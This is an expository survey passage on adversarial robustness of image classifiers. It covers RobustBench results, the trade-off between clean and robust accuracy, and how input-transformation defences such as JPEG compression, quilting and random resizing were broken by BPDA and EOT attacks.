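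RobustBench's entry rules exclude three kinds of model that AutoAttack cannot test reliably: models whose gradients are zero for most inputs, models that make random choices while classifying, and models that solve an optimisation problem for every input. These rules exclude many input transformations, because rounding pixel values, for example, produces zero gradients, and purifiers based on diffusion models usually add random noise. Adversarial training therefore dominates the table partly because of the entry rules. Croce and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias, but argue that the excluded kinds of defence have often made attacks harder to run without making models much more robust.

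AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of a model that meets the rules. A 2020 defence called k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, and was published with a claimed robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and 30 restarts of Square Attack lowered it to 7.40%. In the AutoAttack run, the gradient-free Square Attack had removed more than ten points after the gradient attacks had finished, which was a warning sign. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever this additional drop exceeds 0.2 points.

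### From 44% to 74%

In late 2020, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench that had trained only on the dataset's own 50,000 images scored 57.14%. The best model with additional images scored 65.87%. Both came from one paper, *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, and both used WideResNet-70-16, a very wide network with 70 layers. Later entries on RobustBench used the same network with other training sets, which makes the effect of the data fairly easy to see:

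| Year | Images added to CIFAR-10's own | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | Collected photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 1 million synthetic | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic, from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Other details of the training also changed, so the data do not explain every difference between years. The collected photographs usually come from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon and colleagues, 2019), which selected about 500,000 pictures from a large web collection and labelled them with an ordinary classifier.

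The synthetic images come from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 alone, so the leaderboard does not count them as extra data. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a newer diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Their robust accuracy was 4.6 points higher than that of the best 2021 entry, with half as many images. Going from 1 million to 100 million images in 2021 had added only 1.9 points, so the quality of the images seems to matter at least as much as their number.

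Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from network size and the number and quality of synthetic images. The formulas suggested that earlier record holders had used computation inefficiently. With a better balance between network size and data, and 300 million synthetic images, a WideResNet-94-16 set the present record of 73.71%. A network half as wide reached 71.59%, also higher than any 2023 result.

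The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90% however much computation developers use. To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the attacked images that had fooled their best model and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90% too, because some attacked images no longer look like their original class. Researchers chose the budget of 8/255 assuming that such a change never alters the right answer, but in images of 32 by 32 pixels it sometimes does, so 100% is the wrong target. The human study was small, but if its estimate is about right, the record model still fails on roughly one in six of the attacked images that people can classify correctly.

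Nobody appears to have beaten this model since. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (July 2026) noted that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024.

### Filters added to trained models

A model with the MeanSparse filter scores higher, at 75.28%. A developer can add this filter to a finished network without retraining it. If the value of one of the network's internal features is close to its average over the training images, the filter replaces it with the average, and otherwise leaves it alone. For example, if a feature averages 2.0 and the filter's range is 0.3 either way, a value of 2.2 becomes 2.0, while a value of 2.4 stays as it is. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about the class but give the attacker many places to hide a perturbation.

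The filter also interferes with the attack used to test it. Its output is constant inside the range, so the gradient there is zero and doesn't show that pushing 2.2 a little further would get the feature past the filter. An adaptive attacker can run the real filter forwards but compute gradients as if it were a smooth function. According to RobustBench, Auto-PGD with this change lowered the model's robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%. That is below the 73.71% scored by the same network without the filter, which is the 2024 record holder. MeanSparse had also appeared to raise a 2023 model from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the same adaptive attack lowered that figure to 68.94%.

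All these figures are upper bounds, so they do not prove that the filter makes a network worse, but they do remove the evidence that it helps. Bunzel still gives 75.28% as the top score, which matches the leaderboard's AutoAttack column but not its ranking.

The leaderboard contains an earlier case of the same kind. A 2021 defence took a classifier with 66.56% robust accuracy and added a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. Under AutoAttack, the combined model had 71.28% robust accuracy. Attackers then built adversarial examples against the original classifier and used them on the combined model, which lowered its robust accuracy to 64.20%.

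### Why robustness takes more data

Training an ordinary network long after it has learned its training images perfectly usually does little harm to its accuracy on new images. But Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that during adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaked partway through and then fell, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. Stopping near the peak matched the gains of almost every refinement of adversarial training published since 2017. Their model has a robust accuracy of 53.42% on RobustBench, slightly above the 53.08% of TRADES, the best-known of those refinements, though their network is twice as wide.

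A simplified problem shows why a classifier might need more examples to be robust than to be accurate. Each input has 10,000 features. Each feature has a mean of either +1 or −1 in one class and the opposite mean in the other, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5. The learner is not given these signs. It flips the sign of every feature in the second class's examples, averages all the training examples, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

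A single training example is enough for a clean accuracy of about 99.99%, because the classifier combines 10,000 weakly informative features. The score in favour of the correct class averages 10,000, and its random variation is only about 2,600. But the weights are mostly noise, and an ℓ∞ attacker can exploit a noisy weight as easily as a correct one. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can lower the score by half the sum of the weights' absolute values, or about 20,300, so robust accuracy is close to zero. Averaging ten examples removes enough noise from the weights to limit this reduction to about 7,500, which raises robust accuracy above 99%.

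Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved a general version in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In a family of problems like this one, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, whatever learning method is used.

The theorem explains the benefit of collected photographs better than the benefit of synthetic ones. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 learns from the same 50,000 images as the classifier, so it adds no new observations. It may still have learned regularities that adversarial training on those images misses. It also supplies so many variants that the classifier cannot memorise them, which should reduce the overfitting that Rice and colleagues found.

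### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without saying what an ordinary network of the same design would achieve. Bunzel filled in the missing comparison for all 186 models in four of the leaderboard's tables, using published accuracies. This table gives the average number of percentage points by which the robust models fall short (CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes):

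| Test | Robust models | Shortfall against a matched network | Shortfall, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 models) |

For about half of the models, nobody has published the ordinary accuracy of the exact design, so Bunzel used a related network as a proxy. For example, WideResNet-40-8 is the proxy for the much larger WideResNet-70-16. The proxies make little difference on CIFAR-10, and Bunzel needed none for ImageNet.

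The proxies seem to have introduced an error on CIFAR-100. Bunzel puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, which has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, at 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies a proxy accuracy of 95.34%, exactly the figure given for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. The usual reference network for CIFAR-100 has an accuracy of only 80.75%. If other CIFAR-100 models were compared with the same wrong reference, 17.47 points is too high. The figure of 13.96 points is safer, though it is an average over only ten models.

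These averages also combine models from several years, and the recent ones lose less clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 to 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy. Bunzel gives 96.0% clean accuracy for the ordinary version, which is 3.6 points higher. RobustBench's own ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78%, which is 2.3 points higher. Neither ordinary network was trained on the 20 million synthetic images used for the robust one, so both comparisons may understate the loss in clean accuracy.

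The gap is wider when the comparison is with the best ordinary classifier of any design. The ten most robust models in each ℓ∞ table trail that classifier by an average of 5.85 points on CIFAR-10, 13.06 on ImageNet and 21.21 on CIFAR-100. Part of this gap comes from differences in design rather than from adversarial training.

Combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one can recover some of the lost accuracy. MixedNUTS (2024) does this and reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it requires running both networks.

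Croce and colleagues also found that most ℓ∞-robust models are underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their predicted probabilities suggest. The average mismatch between confidence and accuracy was 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary model, and rescaling the scores removed much of the difference. Many robust models were also worse at detecting images that belonged to none of their classes. But models with higher robust accuracy tended to be more accurate on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded images.

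### Whether the loss is avoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) described data for which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Tramèr and Boneh's example of one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones builds on theirs. With the same numbers, a classifier that averages the weak features drops from about 99.9% accuracy to about 0.1% under the ℓ∞ attack, while one that uses only the strong feature stays at 95%.

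A classifier that combines the strong and weak features still has to trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy. Some inputs have a strong feature of −1 but weak features that lean towards +1. Without an attacker, these are the 5% of inputs labelled +1 whose strong feature is wrong. With an attacker who reverses the weak features, they are the 95% of inputs labelled −1 whose strong feature is right. The classifier cannot distinguish the two cases, so answering −1 more often on these inputs gains up to 19 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost.

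Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier on such data can have a robust accuracy above 19 times its clean error rate. A classifier with 99.9% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 1.9% robust accuracy, and one with 99% clean accuracy at most 19%. Unlike the difficulty that Schmidt and colleagues described, this limit does not go away with more data, because it applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

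Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) gave developers a way to choose their own balance. Their method TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, starts from the fact that a classifier can fail an image in two ways. It can get the clean image wrong, or it can get the clean image right and change its answer somewhere within the budget. The training objective has a term for each:

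minimise over θ: E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) ], where the maximum runs over every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network with weights θ assigns to x, and L is the usual loss on the clean image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attack moves those probabilities, without using the correct label. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The first term is then 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. With β = 6, the second term is 1.36, so training mostly works to reduce the change in the probabilities under attack.

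With β = 1, Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model had 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. With β = 6, it had 84.92% and 56.61%, though AutoAttack later reduced the 56.61% to 53.08%. These results show a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy for one network and one training method, but they do not show that the trade-off is inherent in the images.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argued that robustness need not reduce accuracy. They measured the distance between images of different classes in several standard datasets. Any two CIFAR-10 images from different classes differ by at least about 0.21 in some pixel value, while the attacker may change each value by only 0.031. An attacked image is therefore much closer to its original than to any image of another class, and some classifier could label all of them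 correctly. Yang and colleagues blamed the loss of accuracy on training methods, which fail to make networks smooth enough around the data or to carry that smoothness over to new images.

This separation between real photographs of different classes shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but not that anyone can find it from 50,000 examples. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would be perfectly robust on the training set but would classify new photographs badly. The separation also doesn't determine what an attacked image looks like. Bartoldson and colleagues' volunteers misread some images that were, by this measure, far from any real photograph of another class.

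The leaderboard partly supports Yang and colleagues. Between 2020 and 2023, WideResNet-70-16 gained 8 points of clean accuracy and 13.6 points of robust accuracy, so the earlier models were well short of any unavoidable limit. It is much less clear that the remaining few points on CIFAR-10 can be recovered, and the unexplained gap is larger on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

### Robust models as a source of attacks

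An attacker who cannot see a model's weights can build adversarial examples on another model and hope that they transfer. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, asked whether adversarially trained models are better for this purpose. They took four small ImageNet networks and eight larger ones, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They then attacked 2,000 images using the small networks and tested the results on the large ones. The table shows how accurate the large networks were, so a lower figure means a more effective attack:

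| Attack built on | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained networks | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Attacks built on adversarially trained networks worked better against both ordinary and adversarially trained targets, especially the latter. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes different networks rely on the same visible features. When they mapped which pixels influenced the classification of an ostrich, the adversarially trained network depended on the head, body and legs, and the ordinary one on feather texture and background. A change that disguises the ostrich's body should fool many networks, whereas a change to a texture that one network relies on may fool only that network. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' distinction between robust and fragile features, though a few such maps are weak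 evidence that this is the cause.

The attack in this experiment had a budget of 16/255, eight times the 2/255 used in training. Direct PGD attacks at 5/255 had already brought the adversarially trained networks below 13% accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about attacks of the size that these networks trained against. Croce and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where attacks built on robust models transferred poorly to ordinary models. The larger budget may explain the disagreement, but the images and the attack method also differed.

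The type of adversarial training probably matters too. Tramèr and colleagues' one-step training produced networks with misleading gradients, so adversarial examples made on them transferred less well than usual. An attacker gets more useful gradients from a network that is robust without masking them, and RobustBench offers dozens of such networks for download.

### What a single budget leaves out

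The record is a score at one budget for one kind of change. Scionis and colleagues measured the smallest successful change for each image, which gives a broader score and also a check on the leaderboard's. On 13 models that they had not used to design their tests, their ℓ∞ attacks and AutoAttack differed by an average of 0.2 points at the standard budget, with AutoAttack slightly stronger. The leaderboard's ℓ∞ figures therefore hold up against a partly different set of attacks. Under ℓ2, their attacks lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did, and for one ImageNet model from 20.3% to 15.5%.

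To compare models over all budgets, they measure the area under each model's curve of robust accuracy. They divide it by the area for a hypothetical model that withstands, on each image, the largest change that any tested model withstood, which gives a score from 0 to 100%. At 8/255, a model by Wang and colleagues had 67.8% robust accuracy and one by Gowal and colleagues 66.7%. Over the whole curve, the Gowal model scored 87.7% and the Wang model 83.7%. With 1,000 test images, the difference at 8/255 is 11 images, so the leaderboard's ranking of two such models is not very informative. One weakness of the new score is that adding a better model to the comparison lowers the other models' scores.

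The distance measure matters far more than the budget. The Wang model, trained against ℓ∞ changes, kept 70.3% accuracy under ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 but only 10.4% under ℓ1 changes of up to 12. An ℓ1 budget of 12 lets the attacker turn 12 of the image's 3,072 values from black to full brightness, or spread the same total change over more values. A model trained against ℓ1 changes kept 51.7% accuracy under the same ℓ1 budget and 35.7% under ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255.

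## JPEG compression, image quilting and random resizing: the input transformations of 2017 and 2018

RobustBench excludes many input transformations because AutoAttack cannot test them reliably. Researchers learned from a group of defences that appeared in late 2017 how misleading standard tests can be. Some compress or rebuild an image before classifying it, and others resize and shift it at random. They require no attacks during training and often no retraining. In their designers' tests, they withstood attacks that defeated an adversarially trained model. Within months, other researchers had designed attacks specifically for these defences and reduced the accuracy of the best-known ones to zero.

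### Five ways to alter an image

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five transformations on ImageNet photographs. The first, cropping and rescaling, cuts 30 random 90×90-pixel squares from a 224×224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the classifier's 30 predictions. A perturbation's effect depends on the position of each of its parts, so moving and stretching it should weaken it.

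Bit-depth reduction rounds each brightness value to one of eight levels. The levels are 1/7 (about 0.143) apart, so a change of 8/255 usually leaves a value on the same level. But if the values are spread evenly, about 22% of them cross to the next level, and each of those moves by the full 0.143. The average change is then 0.22 × 0.143, or about 0.031, the same as the attacker's original 8/255. For a linear classifier, rounding therefore concentrates the perturbation in fewer values but doesn't weaken it on average.

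JPEG compression turns each 8×8 block of pixels into 64 coefficients, one for each pattern from coarse to fine, then divides each coefficient by a fixed step and rounds the result. With a step of 20, a perturbation that adds 6 to a coefficient of zero disappears, because 6/20 rounds to 0. The steps are larger for fine patterns, which people barely notice and attackers often use. Guo and colleagues compressed at quality 75 out of 100, a fairly mild setting.

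Total variance minimisation discards a random half of the pixel values and rebuilds the image from the rest. It looks for the image z that minimises

(distance from the input on the kept values) + 0.03 × TV(z),

where TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A faint pattern creates many such differences, so the smoothing should remove it. The attacker also can't know in advance which values the defence will keep.

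Image quilting, the most drastic of these transformations, rebuilds the input from a stored set of a million 5×5-pixel patches taken from unaltered training images. It covers the input with the patches that match it most closely and joins them along the seams where they differ least. Some versions choose at random among the ten closest matches. The resulting image contains no pixels that the attacker altered, although the attacker still influences which patches the defence chooses.

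### Accuracy against an attacker who does not know of the defence

Guo and colleagues measured the size of an attack as the ℓ2 length of the change divided by that of the image, and mostly used attacks of size 0.06. They tested FGSM, a ten-step version of it, and DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which both search for the smallest ℓ2 change that fools the network. Without a defence, these attacks nearly always succeeded. When the defence transformed images only at test time, an ordinary classifier got 40 to 60% of the attacked images right with cropping and 30 to 40% with total variance minimisation or quilting. Its accuracy on clean images without a defence was 76%.

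Retraining the classifier on transformed images helped a good deal. The best combination of transformations and network was right on about 71% of attacked images, compared with 75.10% of clean ones. In that test, however, the attacker had built the adversarial examples on a different, ordinary network. A harder test gave the attacker the retrained network's weights but still kept the transformation secret:

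| Defence | No attack | FGSM | Ten-step FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 65.41% | 49.52% | 43.89% | 44.92% | 41.06% |
| Total variance minimisation | 66.29% | 31.37% | 40.99% | 44.69% | 48.41% |
| Quilting | 69.66% | 39.55% | 33.22% | 34.54% | 30.51% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 80.3% | 69.15% | 5.07% | 1.84% | 22.23% |

The last row shows a network that Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step attacks. Against DeepFool, the transformations look about 20 times as robust as this network. But the attacker knew everything about the network and only part of each transformation defence. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this favours the transformations. They call the attacker "gray-box", but it is black-box by Räber and colleagues' definition because it does not know that the defence exists.

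Guo and colleagues expected their two best defences, total variance minimisation and quilting, to resist informed attackers as well, because both make random choices and include steps that an attacker cannot differentiate. They pointed out that an adversarially trained network, by contrast, is differentiable and therefore open to gradient attacks.

### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, relied on randomness alone. Their defence resizes a 299×299 image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a black 331×331 frame. The number of possible positions ranges from 33 × 33 for a 299-pixel image to 2 × 2 for a 330-pixel image, which gives 12,528 patterns across all sizes. The defence works with an existing classifier and adds almost no computation. With it, four networks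 still correctly classified between 97.3% and 99.3% of the images they had classified correctly without it.

They tested three attackers, none of whom knew which pattern the defence would draw. The first attacked the bare classifier, the second attacked it with the image fixed in the centre of the frame, and the third looked for a change that worked across 21 fixed patterns. For a standard network called Inception-v3, accuracy was:

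| Attack | No knowledge of the defence | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 10/255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The crude one-step attack did more damage than the two iterative ones, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. It isn't conclusive here, because DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner make the smallest change that fools the network, and a slight shift of the image can undo a change that only just succeeds. The last column is more worrying for the defence, because going from one pattern to 21 removed more than a third of the accuracy under Carlini–Wagner. An attacker who covered more patterns might remove the rest. Xie and colleagues dismissed that attack as "computationally impossible" and doubted that it would converge.

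### Three kinds of masked gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* explains why these defences did so well in their designers' tests. A network can learn to mask its gradients during training, as happens with one-step adversarial training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner focused on defences whose construction necessarily masks gradients, and they described three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. Rounding, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, is the plainest cause. Numerical errors can have the same effect.

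Stochastic gradients vary between runs because the defence makes random choices, so a gradient computed on one run may be useless for attacking the model on the next.

Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence repeats a computation many times, feeding each result into the next round. The gradient through the whole loop is a product of one factor per round. Over 100 rounds, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 makes it about 14,000 times larger.

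For such loops, the attacker can sometimes change variables and search only among images that the loop would return unchanged, so there is no need to differentiate through it. The other two kinds need the methods described next.

### Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation

A defended classifier computes f(g(x)), where g is the transformation and f the original classifier. A useful transformation returns an image that still looks like the input, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can pretend that g does nothing when computing the gradient:

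∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

In the simplest form of Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the real transformation on the forward pass, computes the classifier's gradient at the transformed image, and applies that gradient directly to the original image.

In a simplified example, an image has two values, 0.515 and 0.485, and the defence rounds each to the nearest of eight levels, so the classifier receives z = (0.571, 0.429). The classifier is correct as long as the score 2z₁ − z₂ − 0.4 is positive. The score starts at 0.314, and its true gradient with respect to the input is zero, so PGD never changes the input. BPDA uses the classifier's own gradient, (2, −1), so the attacker lowers the first value and raises the second. After one step of 0.01, the values are 0.505 and 0.495, which round to the same levels as before. After a second step, they are 0.495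 and 0.505, which round to 0.429 and 0.571. The score is now −0.114, and the classifier is wrong. The attacker changed each value by 0.02, and the rounding enlarged this change to 0.143.

If a transformation's output does not resemble its input, the attacker replaces the transformation on the backward pass with a smooth function that approximates it. Thermometer encoding requires this because it outputs rows of zeros and ones. Using the smooth function on the forward pass too works much worse or not at all, because the attacker then optimises against a system that differs from the real one. BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong at every step, so the attack usually needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

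### Expectation over Transformation

Against random transformations, the attacker looks for one change that works on average over the draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))],

where t is a random transformation. The attacker can therefore estimate it by sampling a few draws at each step. This method, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who wanted adversarial examples that would survive changes of camera angle and lighting. They 3D-printed a toy turtle with an altered surface pattern, and a classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in only two.

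A small example shows the benefit of averaging. Suppose that a defence puts the image in one of three places at random and that the correct class leads by 0.5 in each. The attacker may move two input values up or down by one unit. The gradient column shows how much the lead shrinks for each unit by which the two values rise:

| Place | Gradient | Reduction from (+1, −1) | Reduction from (+1, +1) |
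|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −2) | 5 | 1 |
| B | (1, 3) | −2 | 4 |
| C | (1, 2) | −1 | 3 |

An attacker who considers only place A raises the first value and lowers the second. That fools the classifier in A but makes it more confident in B and C. The average gradient is (1.67, 1), so EOT raises both values, which fools the classifier in all three places.

This also answers the claim that an attack on 12,528 patterns is impossible, because the attacker doesn't have to evaluate every pattern. Sampling new patterns at each step keeps the perturbation from fitting a fixed set, as it had with Xie and colleagues' 21 patterns. Randomness can still make attacks harder, since a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, but for random resizing the usual limit on perturbation size was more than enough.

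### The 2018 results, defence by defence

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner applied these methods to nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, keeping to the threat model that each paper had set:

| Defence | Gradient problem | Dataset | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Transformations of Guo and colleagues | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
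| Local intrinsic dimensionality, a detector | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning, which switches off random neurons | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend, a generative purifier | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN, a generative purifier | Vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
| PGD training by Mądry and colleagues | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
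| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Of the seven defences with a gradient problem, only Defense-GAN kept more than 10% accuracy. The two defences without one withstood attack, although the claimed accuracy of cascade adversarial training was only 16%, at half the perturbation budget used for the other CIFAR-10 defences.

The attack on the transformations of Guo and colleagues used EOT against cropping, BPDA with the identity function against bit-depth reduction and JPEG, and both methods against total variance minimisation and quilting. It reduced the strongest defence's accuracy from over 60% to 0% with a relative change of 0.01, the smallest that Guo and colleagues had considered and a sixth of the 0.06 in their main comparisons. It also succeeded every time when the attacker chose the wrong class in advance, at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

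With random resizing, accuracy under attack fell from 32.8% to 0.0% at a perturbation limit of 0.031, slightly smaller than the 10/255 used for the original figure. An attack on an image counted as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten random draws.

The detector is unusual on the list because its designers had not proposed it as a defence. Breaking it didn't require an adaptive attack, since adversarial examples that the undefended classifier misclassified with high confidence also passed the detector. PixelDefend added no robustness when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner put it in front of an adversarially trained classifier.

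These results show that nearly every test image still had adversarial examples within the budget after the transformation. They do not rule out every transformation, since randomized smoothing has a proof of robustness. BPDA and EOT also do not make testing automatic. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen later defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks, and no single strategy would have worked on all of them.

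### A differentiable version of JPEG

JPEG had fallen to an informed attacker even earlier. Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, noticed that rounding is the only step of the compression that blocks gradients. They replaced it with

round(x) + (x − round(x))³.

For x = 3.4, the approximation to rounding gives 3.064, which is close to the exact result of 3. Its slope there is 3 × 0.4² = 0.48, whereas the slope of real rounding is zero, so the attacker can now differentiate through the whole of JPEG compression.

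They tested targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks the wrong class, with a budget of 7/255. The table shows how often these attacks succeeded:

| Attack designed for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Quality 25 only | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| All four settings together | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

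An attack that differentiated through JPEG at one quality level did badly at the others, so a defender could gain some protection by keeping the level secret. Attacking all four settings at once removed most of that protection, and weakened the attack by just two points when there was no JPEG compression. Strong compression also reduced accuracy on clean images, from 70.7% to 60.2% at quality 25.

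### Whether protection against uninformed attackers counts

One argument for counting these transformations as defences is that many real attackers do not know what happens to an image before classification, and the originally reported results held against such attackers. Xie and colleagues added their random layers to an adversarially trained network and came second of 107 teams in a 2017 competition in which attackers could not see their targets. The network without those layers came 56th, although the entry also averaged over 30 random patterns per image, which may account for some of the gain. Even Athalye, Carlini and Wagner allow that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who lacks the exact details of the process. A transformation also requires few resources, so a developer may reasonably add one even if it stops only careless attackers.

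One argument against relying on a secret transformation is that attackers can easily guess it. JPEG is an obvious guess, and Shin and Song's combined attack succeeded more than two thirds of the time at every setting they tested, with or without JPEG, so the attacker doesn't need to know which setting the defender uses. Kerckhoffs's principle says that a system's security should not depend on the enemy not knowing how it works. Guo and colleagues invoked it to criticise defences that an attacker could circumvent by changing the attack, but their own tests did not meet that standard. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner accept that a defender may keep some things secret, such as the model's weights or the random draws, but they think a convincing threat model must at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method and send queries. They also don't count extra computing time as a defence,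 because an attack that takes ten seconds instead of one still succeeds.

The protection also shrinks quickly as the budget grows. In Shin and Song's tests with JPEG at quality 75, an iterative attack that did not account for the compression reduced accuracy to 34.6% with a budget of 1/255 and to 9.5% with a budget of 3/255. A fair report of such a defence gives its accuracy against uninformed attackers separately and states the budget. Comparing that figure with the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained model, as Guo and colleagues did, makes the transformation look much stronger than it is.

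### Combining weak defences

Combining transformations that each stop some attacks might stop most of them. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested this idea on feature squeezing, which combines bit-depth reduction with a median filter that replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. Bit-depth reduction is meant to remove small changes to many pixels, and the median filter is meant to remove large changes to a few. The system classifies the original image and both altered versions, and rejects the image if the three outputs differ too much. Against attackers who did not take the defence into account, an early version gave the correct result for 99.74% of a mixed set of clean and attacked images.

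An adaptive attack beat the combination on every image tried. The table gives the average ℓ2 change that the attacker needed:

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median filter, 2×2 | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Both, with detection | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, fooling the combination required only 23% more change than fooling bit-depth reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 it seems to have required less change, which is odd, because an image that fools the combination should normally fool its parts too. This is probably because the attack on bit-depth reduction was far from optimal. It ignored the rounding when computing gradients and checked after each step whether the rounded image fooled the classifier.

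He and colleagues call all these changes small, but this understates the defence's effect. The combination roughly tripled the change needed on both datasets, and the 0.601 needed on CIFAR-10 is above the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 now common for that dataset. But these figures come from a weak attack on about 100 images per dataset, so the true increase is probably smaller.

They also combined three detectors that different groups had designed independently. Fooling all three at once on CIFAR-10 took an average change of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for a network without detectors. One reason the increase was not larger is that the detectors share weaknesses. Adversarial examples built to evade one detector also evaded another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair.

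*ATHENA* (2020) argued that such combinations had been too small. It trains many classifiers, each on images altered by a different transformation, and lets them vote. In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020) examined an ensemble of this type that drew on 72 transformations. When the transformations were reversible, such as flips and rotations, PGD examples built against a single member lowered the ensemble's accuracy to 32.64% on average. With irreversible transformations, such as compression and filtering, accuracy was around 50%, and adding members did not raise it. That 50% probably overstates the ensembles' robustness, because Liao and colleagues tested the irreversible ensembles only with attacks transferred from individual members. They considered it too difficult to carry a perturbation back through an irreversible transformation, which is the problem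 that BPDA addresses.

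## Removing perturbations with diffusion models: DiffPure and its re-evaluations

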